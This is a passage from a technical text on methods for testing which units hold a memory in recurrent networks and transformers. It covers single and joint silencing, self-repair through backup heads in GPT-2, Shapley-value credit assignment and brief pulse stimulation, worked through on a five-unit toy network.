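Measuring too early can also mislead, because a memory may fade slowly. With A, B and C of the five-unit network held at zero, κ starts at 0.90 and its only stable state is zero. After ten time constants, the average interval between pulses in the flip-flop task, κ is still about 0.2, and in a simulation without noise its sign would still give the right answer. The experimenter could conclude that D can hold the bit alone, when κ is decaying to zero. The experimenter can avoid this error by measuring the variable at several times, including some long after the silencing began and, if the silencing was brief, some soon after it ended.

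### Does anything switch on?

The word "recruitment" suggests that backup units stay idle until other units fail. Instead, the remaining units may already have been responding to the silenced unit, in which case silencing it only changes their input. Researchers have examined this question most closely in transformers, the networks behind most language models.

Components in a transformer's successive layers, such as neurons and attention heads (which move information between words), add their outputs to a running total. The model uses the final total to compute a score for every possible next word. A component's direct effect is the part of the correct word's score that comes straight from its output. If researchers delete a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and nothing else changes, the score falls by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3, which is called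 self-repair.

An early example uses sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives something to someone, where the next word should be "John". In the small language model GPT-2 Small, three heads copy the name to the output. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, deleted these three heads and measured how the direct effect of every later head changed. Two of the later heads accounted for 39 per cent of the repair. They normally lower the score of a word that the model is about to predict if it has already appeared in the text. After the deletion, the model predicted "John" less strongly, so these two heads suppressed it less. Other heads acted as backups and began to promote the name only after the deletion. These backup heads attended less to a name while the three main heads were copying it.

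Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in models of several sizes and families running on ordinary text. They found it in many heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head. A substantial part, possibly 30 per cent, came from a step that rescales the running total by its size. Deleting a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the total counts for more, which doesn't require any component to switch on. Another part came from a few neurons that normally oppose the output of earlier components. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

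Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. On their account, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the deleted component in the intact model, and deletion releases this opposition. A single deletion cannot test the idea because it gives only one point on a curve. They therefore changed the signal in small steps, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail, so that one was true and the other false. The models had to say which was which. In each of four language models, one or two neurons were responsible for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons between their values for the two statements. A dose λ of +1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it halfway, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. At each dose they measured the contribution E of later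 components to the correct verdict, and described it with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is how strongly the component follows or opposes them. If γ is negative, the component's support for the verdict grows as the core signal weakens.

A graded experiment separates the two accounts. Suppose a component contributes −1 in the intact model and 0 when the dose is 0. At a dose of ½, it should contribute −0.5 if it responds in proportion, but still −1 if it switches on only when the signal is nearly gone. A component with a linear response can also look idle in the intact model. With own = 1 and γ = −1, it contributes 0 at full dose, 0.5 at half dose and 1 at zero dose. Deletion alone would make it look like a reserve that had switched on, although it had been responding to the signal all along.

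Of the 81 components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½, with a typical error of 9 per cent of a component's range of response. They also tested GPT-2 Small on the sentences about John and Mary, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. In the four larger models, rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent, because replacing a signal with its opposite need not shrink the running total as deletion does.

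This is good evidence that much of what looks like switching on is a response that was already there, but it does not rule out thresholds altogether. Ahmad and colleagues fitted averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a component switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average could still rise in a nearly straight line. Curves for individual pairs would show whether this happens. Three of the ten heads also did not fit the law. The main experiments cover only one task, and only components chosen because their output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsehood.

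These results are from transformers. A transformer's later layers can offset a loss in an earlier layer, but they cannot send activity back to restore it within the same pass. A recurrent network can, so it needs separate tests. In the two-neuron network of Barrett and colleagues, if an experimenter holds neuron 1 at a fixed rate instead of silencing it, neuron 2 should fire at about 300 spikes per second minus that rate. With neuron 1 held at 75, for example, neuron 2 should rise to about 225. Silencing removes inhibition that was there from the start, much as Ahmad and colleagues describe.

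Other recurrent networks could contain real reserves. For example, A might inhibit a ReLU unit so strongly that the unit's total input is below zero. If an experimenter gradually turned A down, the unit's output would stay at zero until its input rose above zero, and would then increase.

The outcome to plot is the remaining unit's contribution rather than the network's performance, because the memory can fail abruptly without any unit switching on or off. For example, if an experimenter scales down the output of all four coding units of the five-unit network together, κ is 1.68 at half strength and 0.49 at 30 per cent, and below about 28 per cent its only stable value is zero.

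### Units that cannot be recruited

A unit can take over only if its activity affects the variable. In the theory of Dinc and colleagues, the activity of tuned-only units such as E does not, so these units cannot be recruited, however many there are. A network with four coding units and a thousand copies of E would look extremely redundant in a recording, but it would still lose its bit if three of the four coding units fell silent.

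If silencing all the presumed coding units does not destroy the memory, the experimenter should first suspect that other units affect it through connections that a low-rank approximation left out.

A unit with a non-zero encoding weight can be recruited only if its input changes when other units fall silent and it has room to respond. The four coding units of the five-unit network have almost no room, because their activity is 0.9985 and the maximum is 1. The network therefore relies on spare drive instead of recruitment. Lack of room is also why the ceiling on firing rates reduced the losses that Barrett and colleagues' network could tolerate.

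### Immediate recruitment and relearning

A tuned-only unit can become a coding unit if its outgoing connections change. Suppose A, B and C are permanently lost, leaving a sum of 0.9, and further training gives E an encoding weight of 0.2. The sum rises to 1.1, and the network again has two stable states, at κ = ±0.55. This relearning restores the network's ability to hold a bit, but not the bit it held when the units were lost. Immediate recruitment uses existing connections and can save the stored bit if it acts before the bit has decayed.

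In an artificial network, immediate compensation is easy to distinguish from relearning. If the weights are frozen during the test, any compensation must be immediate. If training continues after the units are removed, a good final score shows only that the network could learn to do the task without them.

An animal's connections cannot be frozen, and after an injury they may change for weeks. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that briefly silencing either of two forelimb areas alone during a delay did not impair mice's ability to discriminate between stimuli. Its discussion suggests that other areas may have compensated or that the two areas have redundant roles, and distinguishes this from the slower reorganisation after a stroke.

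*Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control* shows how difficult it can be to tell relearning from backup. Some rats regained their ability to grasp after a stroke, following training and a treatment meant to promote the growth of nerve fibres. Using light to silence neurons in the uninjured hemisphere whose fibres had rerouted to the affected side then made their grasping worse. The same light did no harm in rats without a stroke. This difference fits relearning, and the rerouted fibres support that explanation. But the difference alone would not establish relearning, because a backup unit also becomes necessary as soon as the units it backs up are lost. In the five-unit network, silencing C is harmless before A and B are lost but makes the network fail immediately afterwards, even though no weight has changed.

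The time course is more informative. If the animal can still perform immediately after the loss, it did not need to relearn. If it fails at first and improves over days, changed connections are the more likely explanation, although swelling or shock that gradually subsides could produce the same pattern. Brief silencing on a small, random share of trials, such as the 8 per cent used by Voitov and Mrsic-Flogel, leaves less opportunity for relearning. Even then, comparing the first silenced trials with later ones is useful, because an effect that shrinks over sessions would suggest that the animal was learning to cope.

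## Testing units in groups: joint silencing and shared credit

If silencing a unit changes nothing, the unit may be a backup or tuned-only. Silencing it together with other units can show which, but repeating the single-unit test on more trials will not. The five-unit network has ten pairs and ten triples to silence, and it keeps its bit as long as the sum of n × m over the intact units is above 1.

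| Units silenced | Number of such sets | Sum of n × m left | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and one of A–D | 4 pairs | 2.7 | kept |
| Two of A–D | 6 pairs | 1.8 | kept |
| E and two of A–D | 6 triples | 1.8 | kept |
| Three of A–D | 4 triples | 0.9 | lost |

No pair destroys the memory, so an experimenter who stopped at pairs would know no more than after silencing single units. Four of the triples do destroy it, and E belongs to none of them. With A and B already at zero, silencing C as well loses the bit, while silencing E as well does not. (Each test has to last long enough for the slow decay of κ to show.)

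An experimenter can show that C is a backup by finding one set of other units that the network can do without only while C is intact. Showing that E is tuned-only is harder, because the experimenter has to establish that no such set exists for E, and a large network has too many sets to check.

### Dividing the credit

A table of every combination soon becomes too long to read, so researchers often reduce it to one number per unit. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its members. One imagines a network with every unit silenced and restores the units one at a time in a random order. Each unit gets credit for the change in performance when it comes back, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

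φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the number of units, S runs over every set of units without unit i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The term v(S) is the performance measured in a separate run with only the units in S intact. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the units in S come before unit i.

For the five-unit network, let v be 1 if the network keeps its bit and 0 if it does not. Restoring E never changes the result, so E gets zero credit. Restoring A changes the result only if exactly one other coding unit is intact, which is true of six sets of intact units. Three of these sets contain only B, only C or only D, and each has a weight of 1! × 3!/5! = 1/20. The other three also contain E, and each has a weight of 2! × 2!/5! = 1/30. The total for A is 3/20 + 3/30 = 1/4, and B, C and D get the same. The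 order of restoration gives the same answer more quickly, because the second coding unit restored always lets the network keep its bit, and each of the four is equally likely to be second.

Interchangeable units always get equal Shapley values, a unit that never changes the result gets zero, and the values add up to the performance of the intact network minus that of a fully silenced one. The formula gives every size of S the same total weight, so silencing a unit in an otherwise intact network counts for only one fifth of its value in a network of five units, and one hundredth in a network of a hundred. The rest comes from silencing it in networks where other units are already silenced. This lets the Shapley value detect backups, but only a small part of the value describes the network's normal operation.

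### From evolved agents to echo state networks

The method grew out of work on small networks that control simulated animals. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000), in *Who Does What?*, first built a recurrent network of ten units with deliberate traps, including units that could replace one another. They predicted its performance after any combination of lesions as

performance = f(Σ c)

where the sum runs over the intact units, c is a unit's contribution, and f is a curve that never falls as the sum increases. They fitted both to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations. On 230 test combinations, the predictions correlated with actual performance at 0.9978. Silencing single units had missed three units that were involved in redundant interactions. Ranking units by how well their activity correlated with performance had given high credit to a unit that had no effect on performance.

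They then applied the method to three networks that had evolved to control foraging and navigating agents. Two of these relied on feedback from their motor units for memory, and the method assigned those units substantial contributions. The third had a position sensor and did not need the feedback, and the method assigned its motor units almost no contribution.

This model correctly predicts all 32 combinations in the five-unit network if c = 1/4 for each coding unit, c = 0 for E, and the curve jumps from 0 to 1 between sums of 1/4 and 1/2. But no contributions would fit a network whose memory survived only if A and B were both intact or C and D were both intact. The two working pairs, AB and CD, would have the same total contribution as two failing pairs, AC and BD, so the working pairs could not both have larger sums than the failing ones.

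In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) developed the approach further on evolved agents and predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than the single-lesion approach did. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) then based the contributions on Shapley values, which are well defined for any pattern of interactions, including the AB-or-CD case. They called this multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. Biologists also needed to test genes in groups, because deleting a single gene often has little visible effect. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) analysed combined gene knockouts as well as neuron ablations.

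Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared Shapley values with single lesions in a 19-unit network evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. Silencing unit 0 with all 11 of its connections did no harm, but cutting only its inhibitory connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Unit 0 represented the action of doing nothing. Without its self-inhibition, input from unit −4 drove it so strongly that the player froze. Cutting that input as well restored the score.

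Unit 0 ranked first by Shapley value. Since silencing it in the intact network had almost no effect, its credit must come from networks in which other units were silenced too. The ranking led Fakhar and Hilgetag to the inhibitory mechanism, but it did not show that the player needed unit 0 in a normal game.

They also measured how pairs of elements interact, by treating two as one and comparing their joint value with the value that each has when the other is silenced:

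I_ij = φ_(ij) − φ_(i, with j silenced) − φ_(j, with i silenced)

A positive score means that the two units achieve more together than separately, and a negative score means that they overlap. A and B score 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, although backups for each other might be expected to score below zero. When C and D are both silenced, both A and B are needed. When only one of C and D is silenced, either A or B is enough, and these two effects cancel in the average. A and E also score zero (1/4 − 1/4 − 0), so this measure cannot distinguish a backup from a tuned-only unit here. It is better to look at the individual combinations than at the average.

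Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) asked in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* whether a unit's activity reveals its contribution. They began with a model neuron that received 30 sine waves. When the neuron added its inputs, each input's Shapley contribution was identical to the input itself, and when it doubled the sum, the contributions doubled. When it passed the sum through a tanh, the contributions were distorted in ways that depended on all the inputs together.

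Fakhar and colleagues then used an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output weights. It had 36 units and learned to continue a chaotic time series. They took v to be the network's output at each time step, so each unit's contribution varied over time, and the 36 contributions added up to the output. Unit 32's activity hardly changed, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution was large. Across the units, the correlation between activity and contribution ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Activity and contribution were also mismatched in a second network, which generated sine waves of adjustable frequency.

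Differences in output weight explain part of the mismatch. The unit with the largest output weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite. This pattern held in 50 repeats with different random seeds, and it can be corrected for if the output weights are known. The products of weight and activity also add up exactly to the output, so these products and the contributions can be two different but complete breakdowns of the same output. Fakhar and colleagues attribute the difference to how the remaining units interact after some have been silenced. Their result is a good reason not to infer contributions from recorded activity, but the contributions describe effects across thousands of damaged networks, most of them missing many units.

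### The number of tests

N units have 2^N subsets, which is 32 for five units, about a million for 20, and about 1.3 × 10^30 for 100. At a million tests per second, testing every subset of 100 units would take about 40 million billion years. The same 100 units have only 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, but silencing such small sets reveals nothing if the remaining units still supply enough drive. According to *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, earlier versions of the paper's method required full knowledge of a network's performance, or at least an approximation to it.

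The standard solution is to average over a random sample of orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000. For 100 units, this takes about 100,000 tests, which is feasible for a small simulated network. Sampling is much better at separating tuned-only units from backups than at ranking the backups. If 100 units have equal shares in keeping one bit, each share is 0.01, and the sampling error with 1,000 orders is about 0.003, so a ranking of these units would be mostly noise. But a unit with a share of 0.01 has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never making a difference in those orders, whereas a tuned-only unit scores exactly zero in every order if the simulation has no randomness.

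The other solution is to treat groups of units as single players. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention*, a study of stroke patients, treated 11 bundles of nerve fibres as players and the rest of the brain as a twelfth, which gives 4,096 combinations. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the Shapley method to models as large as Mixtral-8×7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters, which has too many individual units to test every combination.

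### Cheaper tests, from language models

Often the experimenter does not need a value for every unit, only a list of the units that take over when a particular set fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, designed a score for this and tested it in transformers. For a unit u and a set S of units that the experimenter already considers important, the score is

comp_u(S) = (effect of silencing u with S removed) − (effect of silencing u with S intact)

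where the effect is the size of the change in the network's output. Scoring each candidate takes two runs, so the cost grows in proportion to N.

On the five-unit network, with κ as the output, silencing C lowers κ by 0.92 in the intact network and by 1.68 when A and B are already at zero, so C scores 0.76. E scores zero. The set S has to be large enough to bring the network close to failure. If S contains only A, C's effect grows only from 0.92 to 1.00, and it does not grow at all under the yes-or-no measure of whether the bit survives. Under that measure, C's effect after the loss of A and B is purely a three-way interaction, which no pairwise test could find. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a unit's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, whether they involve two units or more.

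They also prove that a completely inactive backup can give the same results as an irrelevant unit in every measurement on that unit in the intact model, including its activity and the effect of silencing it alone. Their main test used the three heads of GPT-2 Small that copy a name to the output and eight heads that earlier work had identified as backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29. The score then ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

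Gong and colleagues tested whether any comparable damage would have exposed the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the three main heads in depth and in the disturbance they caused. With these sets, the figure was only about 40 per cent, slightly worse than chance. They also removed the three main heads while freezing the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, so that those eight could not respond. This lowered the preference for the right name by 0.90, against 0.27 when they froze random heads instead. Freezing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57, so the score probably also found some helpful heads that were not among the known eight.

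The evidence is weaker outside this one circuit. Across 12 tests of four mechanisms, the score agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The freezing test would also need changes to work on a recurrent memory. With A, B and C at zero, D cannot hold the bit, but freezing D at its normal activity of +0.9985 keeps κ at about 0.90 indefinitely, because the experimenter is supplying the bit that the network is supposed to remember.

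If a group is small enough, researchers can still test every combination of its units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) did this for six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons are in six different layers and, after the article "an", promote words that begin with a vowel. Silencing all six changed most predictions drastically, while silencing six random neurons changed almost none.

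For the detailed test, Shilov and colleagues silenced nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those six layers and ran all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts. They used KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical, to measure how far the predictions departed from those of the intact model.

| Members of the group kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06–0.07 |
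| layer 5 and layer 14 only | 0.07 |
| layer 5 and layer 12 only | about 0.2 |
| all except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| all except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| none | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the group's effect on its own, but the group works almost as well without it. The neurons can replace one another, as A to D can, but not equally well. Silencing them one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, silencing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The other neurons in the six layers were already silent, so these figures show how well the group's members can replace one another, not how much the rest of the full model would have compensated. Shilov and colleagues also chose the 100 prompts from those on which the group had already proved necessary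 and sufficient.

Replacing a single unit's value can sometimes reveal what silencing it misses. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for networks whose decision depends on the sum of their components. Suppose the decision is "yes" when two components sum to more than 2, and both equal 2.5 on one input and 0.5 on another. Silencing either component changes neither decision. But giving either one its value from the first input while the network processes the second raises the sum to 3 and flips the decision. One swap is enough here, whereas the five-unit network needed two.

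A third option is to remove a pattern across all units at once. If u is a pattern of activity scaled to length 1, the operation is

r → r − (u · r) u

which leaves everything except the component along u. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, used it in a language model of 125 million parameters with a special block of units in each layer that compute logical combinations such as "A and not B". Silencing one unit that distinguished function words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, the unit in which the loss is measured. Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output cost 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a direction that marked sentence boundaries, the factor was 228.

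These ratios are hard to interpret without knowing how much the activity varied along each direction. Activity may vary little along a random direction, so removing it would do little harm whatever the layer computed. A direction with similar variance would be a fairer control. Oskin's figures for whole blocks are also hard to interpret. Removing the logical blocks from all layers raised the loss by 5.16 nats, more than the total of about 3.5 nats from removing them one layer at a time, as one would expect if the blocks could partly replace one another. But removing an equal number of ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats.

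Removing a direction also cannot show which units matter. In the five-unit network, the tuning curves show a pattern of equal activity in all five units. Removing that pattern sets every unit to zero and destroys the memory, but E is as much a part of the pattern as A. Removing the pattern given by the encoding weights also destroys the memory, without acting on E, but an experimenter who already knows those weights does not need the test.

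### How the grouping and the measure change the shares

A unit's Shapley value depends on how the players are defined. If an experimenter treats A and B as one player, the pair can hold the bit alone, and it gets 2/3 of the credit, with 1/6 each for C and D. Dividing the pair's share equally would make A look twice as important as C, although the two have identical roles in the network. If A is grouped with E instead, the pair gets 1/4, and the result doesn't show that E contributed nothing. Groups should therefore be based on independent evidence of similarity, such as the encoding weights, and it is worth repeating the calculation with different groups.

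The measure of success matters at least as much. Suppose the five-unit network sends its output through E alone, and success means giving the right output. Restoring E then turns failure into success whenever at least two coding units are already back, which happens in three fifths of all orders, so E gets 3/5 and each of the others 1/10. These values describe contributions to the behaviour, while the earlier ones describe contributions to the memory, and both sets are correct. Fakhar and colleagues make a similar distinction between contributing to an output and contributing to a score for that output, and leave open whether the same units would rank highest on both. As with single silencing, the value that replaces a silenced unit's activity can also change the result.

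Units with equal Shapley values may still contribute differently in the intact network, even when the players and the measure are the right ones. Suppose either of two units, P and R, can hold a bit alone. P normally holds it and keeps R silent, and R becomes active only if P fails. The memory is lost only if both are removed, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Two units that are always active together, each with n × m = 1.2, would have the same values, because either one alone keeps the sum above 1. The score of Gong and colleagues doesn't distinguish these cases either. R's effect grows when P is removed, but P's effect grows just as much when R is removed, so the experimenter has to decide which one to call the backup. P and R differ only while both are intact, so finding the difference requires leaving both in place, recording whether R's output follows the bit, and changing each unit's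 activity slightly to see whether κ changes.

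## Stimulating chosen units with brief pulses

A pulse is a brief extra input to chosen units, used to test whether they influence the latent variable κ. Unlike silencing, it leaves every unit and connection in place, so there is no loss for the other units to compensate for. The method imitates optogenetics, in which neuroscientists make neurons sensitive to light and then excite or inhibit them with flashes.

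### How to run a pulse experiment

Which units to pulse depends on the claim being tested. To test whether tuning identifies the units that matter, the experimenter pulses the best-tuned units. For an analysis of the weights, a better test is to pulse two sets of units with similar tuning, one with large encoding weights and one with small ones, and compare the effects.

Each unit then needs an input of the right sign, because some units are more active when the bit is positive and others when it is negative. Dinc and colleagues take the sign from the embedding weight. To push κ down, they give a negative input to units with positive embedding weights and a positive input to units with negative ones. An experimenter could follow this rule even in a brain, where the encoding weights are hidden, by inferring the embedding weights indirectly from tuning curves.

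However, the sign of a unit's encoding weight determines whether raising its activity raises or lowers κ. This sign usually matches the sign of the embedding weight in a network that holds a bit, but single units can differ. Unit H, from the section on silencing, has an embedding weight of 1 and an encoding weight of −5, so lowering its activity raises κ. Unit F, from the section on weights, has an encoding weight of 0.9 and an embedding weight of zero, so the rule would give it no input. An experimenter who knows the encoding weights can run the experiment with both sets of signs.

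The pulse also has to be strong enough to change the units' activity. Unit A is nearly saturated when the five-unit network is at rest, so an input of −1 hardly changes its activity, while an input of −5 drives it towards −0.89. A positive input of any size has almost no effect on its activity. A pulse to a coding unit can therefore fail because it is too weak or has the same sign as the stored bit. The experimenter can rule this out by recording the activity of the pulsed units and trying both signs from every stored state.

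A pulse must last long enough for activity to change. A unit's activity moves 39 per cent of the way to its new level in half a time constant and 63 per cent in one. The pulse should also fall between the task's own inputs, because an input arriving at the same time would switch the bit itself.

The experimenter measures κ during the pulse and again several time constants after it ends. If κ shifts and then returns, the units influence the variable, but the attractor has corrected the disturbance. If κ settles at a different stable value, the pulse has changed the stored value. In an artificial network, the experimenter can calculate κ from the encoding weights. Otherwise, decoding κ from units that did not receive the pulse is safest, because a readout that relies on the pulsed units will change even if the memory does not. As in silencing, random sets of units provide a baseline if the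 pulse changes their activity about as much as it changes that of the chosen units.

### A pulse experiment in a flip-flop network

Dinc and colleagues ran such an experiment on the 2-bit network. They had already added 100 units with encoding and input weights of zero, and then random connections among all 200 units. The units had a time constant of 10 ms, and each simulation step covered 5 ms. Each embedding weight of the new units was 1 with a probability of 10 per cent, −1 with a probability of 10 per cent, and otherwise zero, so roughly 20 of the new units were expected to be tuned.

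Without the random connections, the new units would have sent no signals to any other unit, so pulsing them could not have changed the memory. The random weights had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.7/√200 (about 0.05), roughly twice that of the structured connections.

One readout of the memory used the coding units and their encoding weights, and the other was a linear regression on the tuned-only units, fitted to 1,000 time points. The network began in the state (0, 1), and both kinds of stimulation were meant to switch it to (0, 0).

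A single 5 ms pulse to the coding units switched the state, and both readouts showed the change. Repeated pulses over 100 ms to the tuned-only units did not switch it, although during the pulses the readout from those units wrongly indicated a change. The readout from the coding units stayed at the original state. Soon after the pulses stopped, the activity of the tuned-only units matched the original memory again.

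In both cases, the readout from the group that did not receive the pulse was correct. An experimenter who recorded only the stimulated tuned-only units would have seen the bit flip and then flip back, and might have concluded that these units held a memory that another part of the network restored.

### Why random connections barely move κ

A rough calculation shows that the tuned-only units had so little effect because their effects on a coding unit partly cancel. Suppose a pulse changes the activity of 20 of them by 1 each. Each changes the input to a given coding unit by about 0.05, with either sign equally likely. The 20 changes typically add up to 0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22, compared with 1 if they all had the same sign. A pulse of size 1 applied directly to the coding unit is therefore four or five times stronger.

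The indirect inputs also partly cancel in their effect on κ. A direct pulse pushes nearly all the coding units in the direction that lowers κ, while the indirect inputs push some of them one way and some the other. If 100 coding units have encoding weights of equal size, random pushes change κ by about a tenth (1/√100) as much as coordinated pushes of the same strength would. The indirect effect on κ is then about 2 per cent of the direct effect, or about 7 per cent if ten units have most of the encoding weight. Activity that circulates through the random connections could multiply these figures by up to 1.4, but the attractor can still remove a shift of this size.

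Doubling the strength of the random connections would only double the estimate. A greater danger is that the connections generate their own activity. In a large network with only random connections, this happens when their standard deviation exceeds 1/√N, where N is the number of units. Dinc and colleagues used 0.7/√N, safely below this limit. Saturated units respond weakly, so a network resting in a memory state can probably tolerate somewhat more. With much stronger random connections, Dinc and colleagues expect the network to behave like a purely random one, and the memory would be lost even without a pulse.

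The cancellation also depends on the signs of the pulses. Through the random connections, each tuned-only unit has a small indirect effect on κ, positive for some units and negative for others. These effects largely cancelled because the signs of the pulses came from the embedding weights, which were unrelated to the random connections. By the same calculation, matching the sign of each input to the unit's indirect effect would produce a combined effect about 8 per cent as large as the direct effect with 20 units and 40 per cent as large with all 100. The tuned-only units are therefore ineffective when pulses are chosen by tuning, but a pulse designed around the random connections might well disturb the memory.

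### Two limits of the experiment

Dinc and colleagues built the ineffective units into their network, so the result follows from theory when there are no random connections. The simulation tested whether the result would still hold with random connections added, not whether training produces such units. A harder test would pulse units with similar tuning but different encoding weights in a network whose weights all came from training.

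The other limit is that the two groups received different stimulation. The tuned-only units were stimulated for up to twenty times as long, which makes their failure to change the memory more convincing. But probably fewer of them were stimulated. The rule for setting signs gives a full-sized input to every unit whose embedding weight isn't exactly zero. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so the pulse would have reached nearly all 100 coding units but only about 20 of the tuned-only ones. It would be fairer to pulse 20 units from each group, once for 5 ms and once for 100 ms. The theory predicts the same outcome for that test, but in the published comparison the encoding weights are not the only difference between the groups.

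The time step also affects how short a successful pulse can be. In this simulation, a unit covers half the distance to its new level in one 5 ms step, whereas in continuous time it would cover 39 per cent in the same 5 ms. For example, if a strong negative pulse drives all four coding units of the five-unit network towards −1 for half a time constant, κ falls from 3.59 to 0.76 in continuous time and then recovers. In a single coarse step, κ falls to −0.003 and the bit flips. Repeating a pulse experiment with a smaller time step is therefore a useful check.

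### When pulses and silencing disagree

The five-unit network keeps a positive bit if an experimenter holds units A and B at zero, but not if the experimenter holds both near −1. With a pulse, the outcome also depends on duration. Suppose a strong negative input drives A and B towards −1 whatever κ is. Each then pulls κ down with its encoding weight of 0.9, while C and D continue to support the bit:

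τ dκ/dt = −κ + 1.8 tanh κ − 1.8

The right-hand side is negative for every positive κ, so the pulse removes the positive stable state. κ falls from 3.59 and reaches zero after about 1.84τ, when A and B are at −0.68 and C and D are at +0.68. κ returns to 3.59 if the pulse ends before this moment and continues to −3.59 if it ends later.

A pulse to A alone gives

τ dκ/dt = −κ + 2.7 tanh κ − 0.9

which still has a positive stable state, at κ = 1.58. However long the pulse lasts, κ stays above this value, and it returns to 3.59 afterwards. The table compares silencing with strong opposing pulses for every number of coding units.

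| Units | Held at zero | Strong opposing pulse |
|---|---|---|
| E | κ stays at 3.59 | κ stays at 3.59 |
| one coding unit | κ falls to 2.67, bit kept | κ falls to 1.58, bit kept |
| two coding units | κ falls to 1.68, bit kept | bit flips after 1.8τ |
| three coding units | κ decays to 0, bit lost | bit flips after 1.0τ |
| four coding units | κ decays to 0, bit lost | bit flips after 0.7τ |

C and D can hold the bit when A and B are silenced, but the pulse shows that they lose it when A and B drive them toward the opposite value. An experimenter who had only silenced pairs of units might have concluded that A and B play no part in storing the bit.

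A pulse to A alone also fails to flip the bit, so this outcome does not distinguish A from E. But κ drops by about 2 during the pulse to A and not at all during the pulse to E, so measuring κ during the pulse can tell the two apart.

A weaker pulse can still flip the bit if it lasts longer, but only if its strength is above a threshold. With an input of −3 to both A and B, the bit flips after about 2.6τ instead of 1.8τ. With an input weaker than about −2.2, a positive stable state remains and the bit never flips. Dinc and colleagues show the same kind of change in their 2-bit network. A steady input along the first channel's input weights removed two of the four stable states, (0, 0) and (0, 1), and forced the network into one of the other two. To rewrite a memory this way, a pulse has to remove the current stable state and last long enough for the activity to cross into the region that leads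 to another.

### Networks that cancel the pulse

It may seem obvious that the best way to influence a network is to stimulate it along its strongest connections. Wan and Rosenbaum (2026), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, found that this can be one of the worst ways. They call the effect low-rank suppression, and their simplest example is a linear network,

τ dz/dt = −z + W z + x

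where z lists the activities of the units and x the inputs. W is the sum of weak random connections and one strong component, which is c times a pattern u that serves as both the embedding pattern and the encoding pattern. With c = −10, an input along u produced a response more than 11 times smaller than an input of the same size in a random direction.

Negative feedback explains this. Without the random connections, activity along u settles where z = −10z + x, so z = x/11. Activity in other directions gets no feedback from the strong component and settles at x. In general, activity along u settles where z = cz + x, so the response is x/(1 − c). Positive feedback therefore increases the response, and a c of 0.5 doubles it. If c is above 1, activity grows without limit in a linear network, but in a network with a tanh it grows only until the units saturate. The five-unit network holds its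 bit this way, with a c of 3.6 near κ = 0. Wan and Rosenbaum consider only networks near a stable equilibrium, where c must be less than 1, so a strong component of this symmetrical kind has to provide negative feedback.

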